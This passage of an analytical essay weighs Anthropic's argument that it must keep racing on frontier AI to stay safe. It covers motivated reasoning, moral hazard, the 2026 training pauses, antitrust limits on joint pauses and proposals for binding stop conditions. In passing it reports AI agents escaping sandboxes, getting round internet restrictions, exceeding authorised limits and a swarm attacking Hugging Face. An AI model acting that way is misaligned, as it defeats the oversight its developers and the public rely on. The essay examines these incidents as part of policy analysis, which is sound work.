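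Amodei sounded quite different on the day the shares began trading. He said that Anthropic aimed to improve the whole industry whether it was ahead or behind (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He also promised to take as long as necessary over training and release and not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later he disclosed the six-week training delay, so Anthropic has acted on these statements to some extent. But if Anthropic can improve the industry while it is behind, much less of what it does to get ahead is necessary.

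Amodei has also argued that the conflict is smaller than it looks. He told *Fortune* in 2025 that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same thing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He must be partly right, because customers don't want a model that deletes their files. But customers pay to protect themselves. They have little reason to pay for filters that stop a stranger from making a weapon, and some of Anthropic's scientific customers find those filters a nuisance. High sales are therefore poor evidence about the dangers the survival argument is meant to address.

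### How motivated reasoning would show

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to accept an argument more easily because one likes its conclusion. It rarely feels like dishonesty. People recheck results they dislike and stop checking when they get an answer they like, so their errors mostly favor the conclusions they want.

Small biases in the inputs can greatly change the firm's estimated net benefit. In the worked example, the firm lowered catastrophe risk by 2.5 percentage points. If a manager shifts four of the inputs by a fifth in the firm's favour, she puts the chance of deciding the outcome at 30% instead of 25%, the risk from the firm's own systems at 12% instead of 15%, its good influence at 1.2 points instead of 1, and the harm from racing at 1.6 points instead of 2. The benefit rises to about 4.6 points. A critic who shifts the same inputs by a fifth the other way gets about 0.6.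 The manager's answer is seven times the critic's, even though no single estimate would look unreasonable to a colleague.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in the Silicon Valley bubble believe their work is good for humanity. She said someone inside it might not even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. People usually defend Anthropic's staff by saying they are sincere, but her description fits sincere people better than cynical ones.

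An outsider can't see a developer's motives but can look for signs of them, such as reasons that change while the conclusion stays the same. Anthropic's early supporters understood that it would stay behind the frontier for safety's sake, and Amodei now says that safety works far better from the frontier. Either view could be right, and people should be willing to change their minds. But if nearly every change over many years also permits more growth, coincidence is a poor explanation. The Pentagon refusal and the strict biological filters are evidence against such a pattern, so an assessor should list all the changes, not only the embarrassing ones.

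Another sign is that a person wouldn't accept the same argument from a competitor. Before defending a shortened test, Anthropic's managers could ask whether they would believe the same defense from OpenAI.

Staff can also decide in advance what would change their minds. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic asks Anthropic's employees how they would find out that they ought to leave, and how they would come to do it. One employee has given part of an answer in a public discussion. He wrote down his personal limits before he joined in 2021 and added to them as new issues arose. He would quit over a severe or wilful breach of the scaling policy, for instance, or if the company abolished the Trust without a good replacement. He also resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as reasons to stay or keep quiet.

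This is better than most people manage in any job. But another participant asked him what could still count as a breach, since Anthropic had rewritten the policy by the proper procedure and dropped the part that mattered most to many readers. Others doubted that the Trust had much practical power to lose. A limit tied to a company document changes when the company edits the document, so it would be safer to tie it to an event, such as the release of a model that the company's own testers said was not ready.

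### Among rivals

Any developer can call itself the careful one, and several have, though they disagree about what care is. Anthropic points to its safeguards, while Musk founded xAI on the idea that a truth-seeking AI will spare humanity. Anyone who believes the argument can take it as permission to proceed, so it can't by itself keep careless developers out. OpenAI and Anthropic are also each other's most likely replacements, so if each claims to be more careful than the company that would replace it, at most one of them is right.

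OpenAI can also point to Anthropic as proof that someone will build powerful AI even if OpenAI doesn't, and Anthropic can say the same of OpenAI. Both forecasts are accurate, partly because both companies act on them by building powerful AI themselves.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, raise this self-fulfilment objection in a related debate about AI systems that may have moral interests. They argue that making such systems safe could easily involve confining, deceiving or altering them in ways that would be wrong, and that developers should delay building them until someone has solved these problems. A developer might reply that less scrupulous people will build them anyway. The objection is that developers who act on this reply can help create the race they say they are responding to.

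How much this matters depends on why rivals are racing. If a rival would carry on for money or glory whatever anyone else did, the careful developer is right to fear it, and restraint would not have removed that fear. If the rival is racing mainly out of fear, the careful developer has created some of the danger itself. Developers seldom say which kind of rival they think they face.

#### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

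Decision theory offers a more formal version of the objection. Under ordinary causal reasoning, a developer asks what its own choice will bring about if the others' choices stay fixed. Under functional decision theory, which some AI safety researchers favour, it chooses as if it were deciding what everyone who reasons the same way will do. In the earlier example of three reckless developers, each could say that it added only about three percentage points to an 89% risk. But if all three reason alike, they are choosing between an 89% risk and none.

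Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first big funding round. People often ask him why he invests in a technology he fears. He has conceded in a public discussion that criticism of these investments is fair from the viewpoint of functional decision theory. His policy has roughly been to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe, and he says he is open to improving that policy.

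He wants any improvement to take account of three facts. Well-known AI founders raise money easily, so Anthropic would probably have raised ordinary venture capital from the start without him. He can give more when his investments do well. His giving is needed most if AI advances very fast, which is also when AI shares pay best.

The last of these is a clever kind of insurance, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic being good. But the first applies the replacement argument to money. Every worried investor can say that someone else would have invested, so a company can fill a whole funding round with worried investors. Tallinn also admits that his investment may have signalled approval, a concern that made him hesitate at the time. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

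Wei Dai, a computer scientist who turned down the chance to invest in Anthropic, doesn't think the decision theory settles much. He suspects that people's choices are hardly linked in the way the theory requires. Investors differ in their appetite for risk, their moral views and their opinion of the founders, so perhaps nobody reasons enough like Tallinn for his choice to be linked to theirs. Dai declined because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger, and because he worried that owning shares would bias him.

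Carlsmith replies that some of the other racers would not stop whatever Anthropic did. Even under a theory on which you choose for everyone who reasons like you, you have no control over people who don't. Suppose five developers are equally likely to decide the outcome. Three are careful and reason alike, and their systems carry a 15% risk, while the other two carry 30%. With all five racing, the overall risk is 21%. If the careful three stop together, it rises to 30% unless the other two become safer. Stopping lowers the overall risk only if the slower race gives those two enough time to bring their own risk below 21%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the theory doesn't automatically favour stopping. The case for stopping gets stronger with every additional developer that would stop too.

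Karnofsky doesn't think the race is mainly a coordination problem, in which everybody wants to slow down and nobody dares to go first, because too many of the people racing don't want to slow down. Yet Anthropic explains its position in its own policy as a collective action problem. In his September essay, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down, arguing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but expects most of the slowing to be industry-wide.

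If Karnofsky is right, a voluntary agreement is unlikely, and a developer that waits for one will in practice keep building AI. The realistic remedy would then be a law that binds people who don't want to slow down. If he is wrong, and several developers would stop if they trusted the others to stop too, then each developer's insistence on continuing is part of the reason the others continue.

### Among governments and funders

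Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the cost. The standard example is a bank that is too big to fail. In 1984 American regulators rescued Continental Illinois, then the country's seventh-largest bank, and protected all its depositors and lenders, including the uninsured ones. A senior regulator then told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. The economists Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw later found that shares in those banks had risen on the news.

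Continental's shareholders lost nearly everything and its top managers lost their jobs, so a rescue can be painful for the people who caused the trouble. The hazard comes from a rescue's effect on lenders. Suppose, ignoring interest, that a bank has $10 million from shareholders and $90 million from lenders. It can make a safe investment that returns $105 million, or a gamble that is equally likely to return $130 million or $60 million. The gamble returns $95 million on average, a loss of $5 million.

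| | Safe investment | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | $105 million | $95 million |
| Shareholders' average payout, if the state guarantees the loan | $15 million | $20 million |
| Average cost to the public | Nothing | $15 million |

With the guarantee, shareholders prefer the gamble. They keep $40 million if it succeeds, and the public covers the $30 million shortfall if it fails. Without the guarantee, lenders who expected the gamble would demand $120 million back if it succeeded, to make up for their losses if it failed. The shareholders' average payout from the gamble would drop to $5 million, and they would choose the safe investment if they could convince lenders that they would do so. The guarantee causes harm because lenders who are repaid either way stop caring what the bank does.

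#### OpenAI's backstop

A safety-focused AI developer could gain similar protection if a government believed its failure would hand power to China or to someone reckless. OpenAI came close to asking for such protection. On 5 November 2025 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that she was looking for banks, private equity and perhaps government to help pay for its chips. She spoke of a "backstop", which is very nearly the mechanism in the table: a guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper and let the company borrow more relative to its own money.

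She withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. If it got things wrong and couldn't fix them, he wrote, it should fail and other companies would carry on.

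The episode is only weak evidence that AI developers already have the protection banks enjoy. No guarantee followed, and the government gave a good reason for refusing one. Sacks's reason also answers the survival argument, because he found it reassuring that other developers could replace one that failed. Altman accepted that this applied to his own company. A developer can't easily tell taxpayers that others would do its work well while telling the public that the world depends on its survival. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also suggests that developers lack the banks' protection, since officials were willing to cripple one developer when they had others to buy from.

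But a promise not to rescue anyone is easy to make before a crisis. AI companies are also becoming more entangled with one another, as banks were. Anthropic owes at least $417 billion for chips and servers whatever happens to its business, and Google and Amazon are its shareholders, suppliers and resellers. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears that if AI disappoints, there will be a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, bad debts and promised revenue that never arrives. A government facing that would have financial reasons to rescue a developer, and a developer with a reputation for safety could offer safety as a more admirable reason.

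#### The costs nobody can insure

Even without a bailout, a developer can leave others to bear losses from a disaster. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, counting staff options and similar claims. If its systems caused $10 trillion of damage, shareholders would bear at most 15% of it and everyone else the rest.

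In an interview published on the same day as Friar's remarks, Altman said that when something gets big enough, the federal government ends up as the insurer of last resort, whether or not anyone has written that down. He later explained that he had meant disasters such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and that he didn't want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. He was probably right about what would happen, and a developer that expects the government to cover such losses has less reason to pay for prevention.

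The banking analogy fails for extinction, because no government can compensate anyone for it. An AI developer's managers would die too, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than any banker has. That reason is still too weak, since each manager bears one eight-billionth of the loss and receives a far larger share of the profits. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone, so financial markets won't make it careful enough either.

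Funders could supply some of it, but Anthropic's public shares give their holders no effective say. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety, which he called a problem of governance. Lenders have more leverage than shareholders because they can refuse to lend or write safety conditions into a loan, provided they don't expect the state to repay them.

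### Among lawmakers

Critics also say that the argument serves companies that are already ahead. Any rule with a fixed cost favours large firms. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is a tiny share of Anthropic's current revenue but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $100 million. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and of damaging start-ups.

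Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from California's SB 53, and that it sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by hurting them. This answers part of the charge, since a company trying to crush small competitors would not ask for a law that exempts them. But start-ups that buy Claude are customers, and the charge is more serious when it concerns developers that compete with Claude.

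Open-weight models are the hardest case. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, it can't withdraw the model, monitor how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. A rule that requires developers to monitor users or switch off a dangerous model is therefore a moderate expense for Anthropic but close to a ban for an open-weight developer. In late 2025, the computer scientist Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. LeCun wasn't neutral either, since he had spent years at Meta defending open models.

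The commercial stakes grew much larger in 2026. In August, open models processed more than half the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13% in April, and the Chinese company Moonshot was selling one at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of spending on the platform, according to Yeni Şafak. Strict rules on open models would protect that income whether or not they improved safety.

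Amodei has said that he doesn't care whether a competing model is open, only how good it is. That may be how he thinks about competition, but customers on Vercel care about price, and open models are cheap. The danger could also be real even though Anthropic would profit from a ban. Kreps expects Chinese open models to tell users whatever they ask, and wonders whether Anthropic and OpenAI will loosen their safeguards to keep up. If both happen, the careless models would do harm through their own users and also by leading rivals to become less careful.

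Lawmakers can base the rule on what a model can do, without settling what Anthropic wants, and exempt open models that independent testers find can't give serious help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure. An open-weight developer could then comply by showing that its model is weak in those areas, and Anthropic would have to meet the same standard before releasing a new Claude. Anthropic's draft federal bill partly did this by covering only very large developers. But it also made dangerous models hard to block, which would have helped every company at the frontier, including Anthropic. The charge of favouring incumbents applies more to that provision than to the start-up exemptions Amodei usually cites in reply.

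## Comparing the choices between racing and closing down

People who make the survival argument usually compare a firm that keeps racing with a firm that no longer exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) comes close to this when he writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also says that building it too fast is reckless and that Anthropic has looked for a middle way. But there are several middle ways, and they differ considerably in how much the firm gives up and how much danger they remove.

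A firm can follow the leaders instead of trying to lead. It can hold back finished models or pause its riskiest training. It can also give up products and do only safety research, join a rival it trusts, or slow down together with its rivals. A defender of racing has to show that racing is better than all of these options, which is much harder than showing that it is better than closing down.

### Following the leaders

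A follower trains capable models but releases each one only after a competitor has released something as good. Anthropic did roughly this until 2024. A follower loses sales, because many customers want the best model, and has less influence over how the most powerful systems turn out. But it takes some pressure off other firms, since no rival has to launch early in response to a model weaker than its own.

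In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei concedes part of the case for following rather than leading. He says that being ahead accelerates the field, and adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. His best example doesn't seem to need a lead. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about why they lost them.

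The three sets of inputs used earlier give a rough idea of what following might be worth. The estimates assume that a firm that follows has 40% of its former chance of deciding the outcome, adds a quarter as much risk by racing, and keeps all its good influence on rivals. They also assume that a firm doing only safety research has no chance of deciding the outcome, adds nothing to the race, and keeps half its influence. The last column gives the average if the unfavourable inputs have a 60% chance of being right and the other two sets 20% each.

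| Net reduction in catastrophe risk, in points | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | −2.8 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| Following | −0.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Safety research only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Closing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Racing does best under the middle or favourable inputs. But following scores only 0.6 points lower in the middle case and avoids nearly all the damage in the unfavourable one, so it does much better overall with these weights. If the middle inputs had the 60% chance instead, racing would do better. The assumptions about following are invented, and anyone who thinks that only the leader matters would make them much less generous to following. Still, a firm that insists on leading should be able to say which of these assumptions is wrong.

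### Holding back a model or a training run

A developer that delays releasing a model loses sales but protects the public from misuse in the meantime. The delay doesn't stop the model from escaping the laboratory, or the company from using it to build the next one. Musk said after Amodei's September essay that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If the main danger is recursive self-improvement, his suggestion would do almost nothing to reduce it.

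Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before a new model is used to help build its successors, a use that a release delay would not prevent. In a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Amodei says the wait prevents the tightest version of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next. Safety research is exempt. The company gives up little by waiting, since it can still use its older models, and the wait removes correspondingly little risk.

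Pausing risky training addresses dangers that arise before a model is finished. It causes little disruption when the company can identify exactly which training is risky. Turning off a few training environments for a month inconveniences some engineers, but delaying pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from data, postpones everything that follows.

### Leaving the race without closing

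A firm could also stop selling frontier models and do only safety research, publishing what it finds. Safety research seems to need only a small part of a frontier developer's resources. In September, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it uses for research and development had recently gone to safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*.

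The harder problem would be access, because a safety laboratory with no frontier models would have to study other companies' models, and those companies would decide how much it saw. It would also lose most of its revenue. Anthropic has promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing capacity, and if it tried to resell that capacity, the most likely buyers would be its competitors.

Another way to leave the race is to help a careful rival, as OpenAI promised to do in its charter. OpenAI said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. If OpenAI kept the promise, it would lose its independence and its investors would lose much of what they hoped to earn. The race would have one fewer competitor and the careful project would gain staff and computing power, but power would be concentrated in fewer hands.

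OpenAI's promise to help a better rival is weak because OpenAI decides which rivals count as safety-conscious and share its values, so it never has to admit that a rival is better. Two outside rankings put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI on safety, and Anthropic is close to the front in AI development, yet the two companies still compete fiercely.

If all the developers slowed down together, each would lose less than under any of the other options, because they would keep their relative positions. This would also remove the most risk, since the careless developers would slow down too. But it depends on others agreeing, and on someone checking that they comply.

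### The pauses of 2026

Until 2026, nobody had much evidence about what a frontier developer loses by holding back. Then the two leading companies stopped some of their work several times in four months.

| Made public | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier training run of this type | Until 28 August |
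| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until confident of extra safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January |

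OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, and that OpenAI moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days later.

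Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after that. By the end of September, Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's widely used index of model quality.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. It began after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions on 20 September. A few days later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

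None of this ruined either company. Axios reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, up from more than $40 billion reported in mid-August. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Both figures are unofficial and date from the first days of the longer September pause, so they are evidence only that the August pause did little damage. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

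Anthropic's record flotation shows that investors didn't mind its summer pauses much. It reveals less about their view of the delay to pretraining, which the company announced only after its shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also put new frontier releases on hold until it is better at spotting misuse, and will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. Some customers have probably left Anthropic, though nobody has published a count.

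### What a longer pause would cost

A frontier developer can survive a delay of several weeks, but that doesn't show it could safely pause for a year or two.

A company can pause for a few weeks and live on the models it has already released, but a long pause does it much more harm because its rivals keep improving. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software task an AI system can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that continues, and a firm that pauses alone resumes exactly where it stopped, its models could handle tasks about four-fifths as long as its rivals' models could after six weeks, an eighth as long after a year, and a sixty-fourth as long after two years. A real firm would catch up faster by copying what others had published, but it would still have to find customers and keep its researchers while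 it was behind.

The pauses were also partial. OpenAI kept selling its existing models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has continued smaller-scale internal research during its pretraining delay, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. It also says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Some of that work would have been necessary anyway, so the delay sets Anthropic back less than it otherwise would.

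In August and September, the two closest competitors were both holding something back, so neither could take full advantage of the other. The market was also growing fast enough to hide a loss of share. Anthropic's winter delay may be a better test, because Google has kept releasing models. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

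### The case against pausing alone

In a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic argued that a lone pause would be easier to arrange than a joint one but would mainly change which company was in front, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026). It said a lone pause would not create the wider public deliberation that is missing, and might make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other frontier developers verifiably did so too.

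The June essay's argument is a good one against pausing alone to buy time for the whole world, but a much weaker one against pausing to fix your own model. If a company's agents keep escaping, it makes the world safer by stopping until it can contain them, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's delay from November to January was this second kind of pause, so it doesn't contradict the essay. The argument also assumes that it matters a great deal which company leads. In a field where the lead changes every seven weeks or so, a careful company's short pause gives its rivals very little advantage.

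On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a one-sentence open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex (2026). Notebookcheck counted 1,293 names within days, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People who disagree about whether to slow down now could all sign the letter because the request was for the means to slow down later.

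Amodei went further in September. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He now thinks researchers could use the extra time well. He gives two reasons for urgency: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as the one that attacked Hugging Face might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

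He proposed three steps. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. He said that limiting the rate of progress did not mean halting training.

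#### What happened after the September essay

Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. But President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two countries did later set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

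Evaluators have since started work at Anthropic, where they were supposed to get desks, badges, laptops and permissions much like those of the company's own risk staff. Mowshowitz thinks the developers are doing something useful but, because they have trade secrets to protect, are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each threshold. They also want common standards so that cautious companies don't lose out to faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI says it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable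 standards. That is a practical reason to give outsiders access to every developer, because a company that can't see its rivals' precautions will tend to assume they are weak.

Each of the two leading companies has done more on its own than readers of the June essay might have expected, but the two have not yet agreed to slow down together.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

American competition law is one reason a joint pause may be difficult. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever their justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead thinks a joint pause might well count as one, because in form it is an agreement to stop developing and selling products.

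The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers are told and pause similar work, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also no assurance that anyone will stop. A formal contract offers more assurance but is far riskier legally. In a middle version, each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who can trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

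Firm commitments and penalties for cheating make a pause believable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement. The companies also cannot count on safety as a defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Act. Felstead allows that a court might see catastrophic AI risk differently, but a company that lost would owe triple damages, so its lawyers may reasonably advise against joining a pause.

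This obstacle is real, but regulators could reduce it by issuing guidance on safety agreements. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024, according to Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Congress could largely remove the obstacle by requiring developers to stop at stated thresholds, because developers wouldn't be conspiring if they stopped to obey a law. Some people distrust that remedy. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

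Competition law doesn't prevent a company from stopping alone, letting evaluators in, or publishing the conditions under which it would stop. A developer that blames the law for the lack of a joint pause can still be asked whether it has done these things.

### Writing conditions that would bind

Both companies have said in general terms that they would stop. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if he is wrong and then act on it. Outsiders also cannot see when someone's beliefs change, so they cannot tell when the promise to stop applies.

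Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer a way to test such promises. They want every developer to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An adequate answer includes a named person, a date, a number, and a method of stopping that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions like these, so they have a stake in the subject, but a company can pass their test without buying anything.

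The trigger should be measurable, so that people who disagree about AI can agree on whether it has occurred. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. This is a number, and OpenAI promises to publish it. But perplexity measures ability, while OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

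Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each new generation took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. A company would also state beforehand which checks it must finish before taking the next step. By that standard, 14 days looks short. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, and METR published its review of the risk from Anthropic's July models in November. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require is closer to the time such checks have taken.

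A named person needs the power to stop a training run, not just to recommend a halt. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. The person who can stop a training run needs similar protection, and their pay shouldn't depend on the launch.

Outside evaluators embedded at a developer can inspect its work and raise the alarm, but they can't stop anything. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that supervisors have funding the bank doesn't control, a known series of steps for escalating a dispute, and the power to act at the end of it. They propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund and letting them block a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size or letting agents work outside a sandbox. Even strong powers help only if someone uses them. The Swiss regulator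 worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

One proposal is for binding stops to take effect once a set number of developers have signed, because a stop that bound only one developer would put it at a disadvantage. This arrangement resembles the shared auditor in Felstead's analysis and would carry some of the same legal risk.

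The company should record the decision before acting on it, including who made it and whether anyone objected. It would publish a summary that names any executive who overrode a warning, and it would give the supervisor the evidence and the objectors' names.

A condition with all four parts might require a named officer to stop training an agent's model within a day if the agent gets out of its test environment. Training could resume only after a reviewer whom the company can't dismiss had published an assessment, and the company would have to publish its reasons for resuming. The pauses of 2026 show that OpenAI and Anthropic can stop. But as far as the public record shows, the decision was up to their executives, who mostly made it after something had gone wrong.

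Leaving the race permanently needs its own conditions. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day have to leave alone, but he didn't say when. The premises of the survival argument suggest some conditions, because several of them could fail in ways that outsiders would see. Anthropic could promise to leave if two successive independent comparisons found it no safer than the companies likely to replace it, or if its executives overrode a safety stop to protect a launch. It could also promise to help a more careful developer that took a clear lead, with an outside panel deciding which developer qualified.

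Anthropic's founders hold just over half the votes on ordinary matters, so they couldn't easily blame shareholders if they broke such a promise. But they would be giving up far more than six weeks, so publishing the conditions would be easier now, before any of them is close to being met.

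## Asking whether the harm may be done even if others would do it

Suppose a careful outsider concludes that Anthropic lowers the risk of catastrophe. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would then say the company should carry on unless it could do more good some other way. Most people don't judge acts by results alone. They wouldn't let a surgeon kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, even though four more people would live. Half a century ago, philosophers were already debating a case much closer to Anthropic's, which involved chemical weapons rather than AI.

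### George and the keener chemist

Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, describes George, a chemist who can't find work. He is in poor health and has small children, and his wife's job strains the family. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the post will go to a chemist who has no such objections and will pursue the work more zealously.

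Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, say George should take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. The survival argument is nearly the same, except that the developer would raise money through a stock-market flotation rather than earn a salary.

In a companion case, Jim arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty Indians shot as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as his guest, the privilege of shooting one of them, and will then free the others. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

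Williams thinks the utilitarians are wrong about George and probably right about Jim. He objects that they find both answers obvious, because they leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he does himself. If Jim refuses, it is Pedro who kills the twenty people, and if the captain then told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. A developer makes the same excuse when it says its rivals leave it no alternative to a risky release, because it still chooses the release, however tempting the rivals may have made it.

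Williams also argues that a person who treats his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation loses his integrity. This applies better to Anthropic's staff than to Anthropic itself, since a company has no convictions of that kind.

George's case also differs from Anthropic's in a way that weakens Anthropic's argument. George would do good by working slowly, but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to work about as fast as the rivals it fears, so it must justify itself by the quality of its safeguards, which is much harder to assess than George's lack of zeal.

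### Glover's bandits

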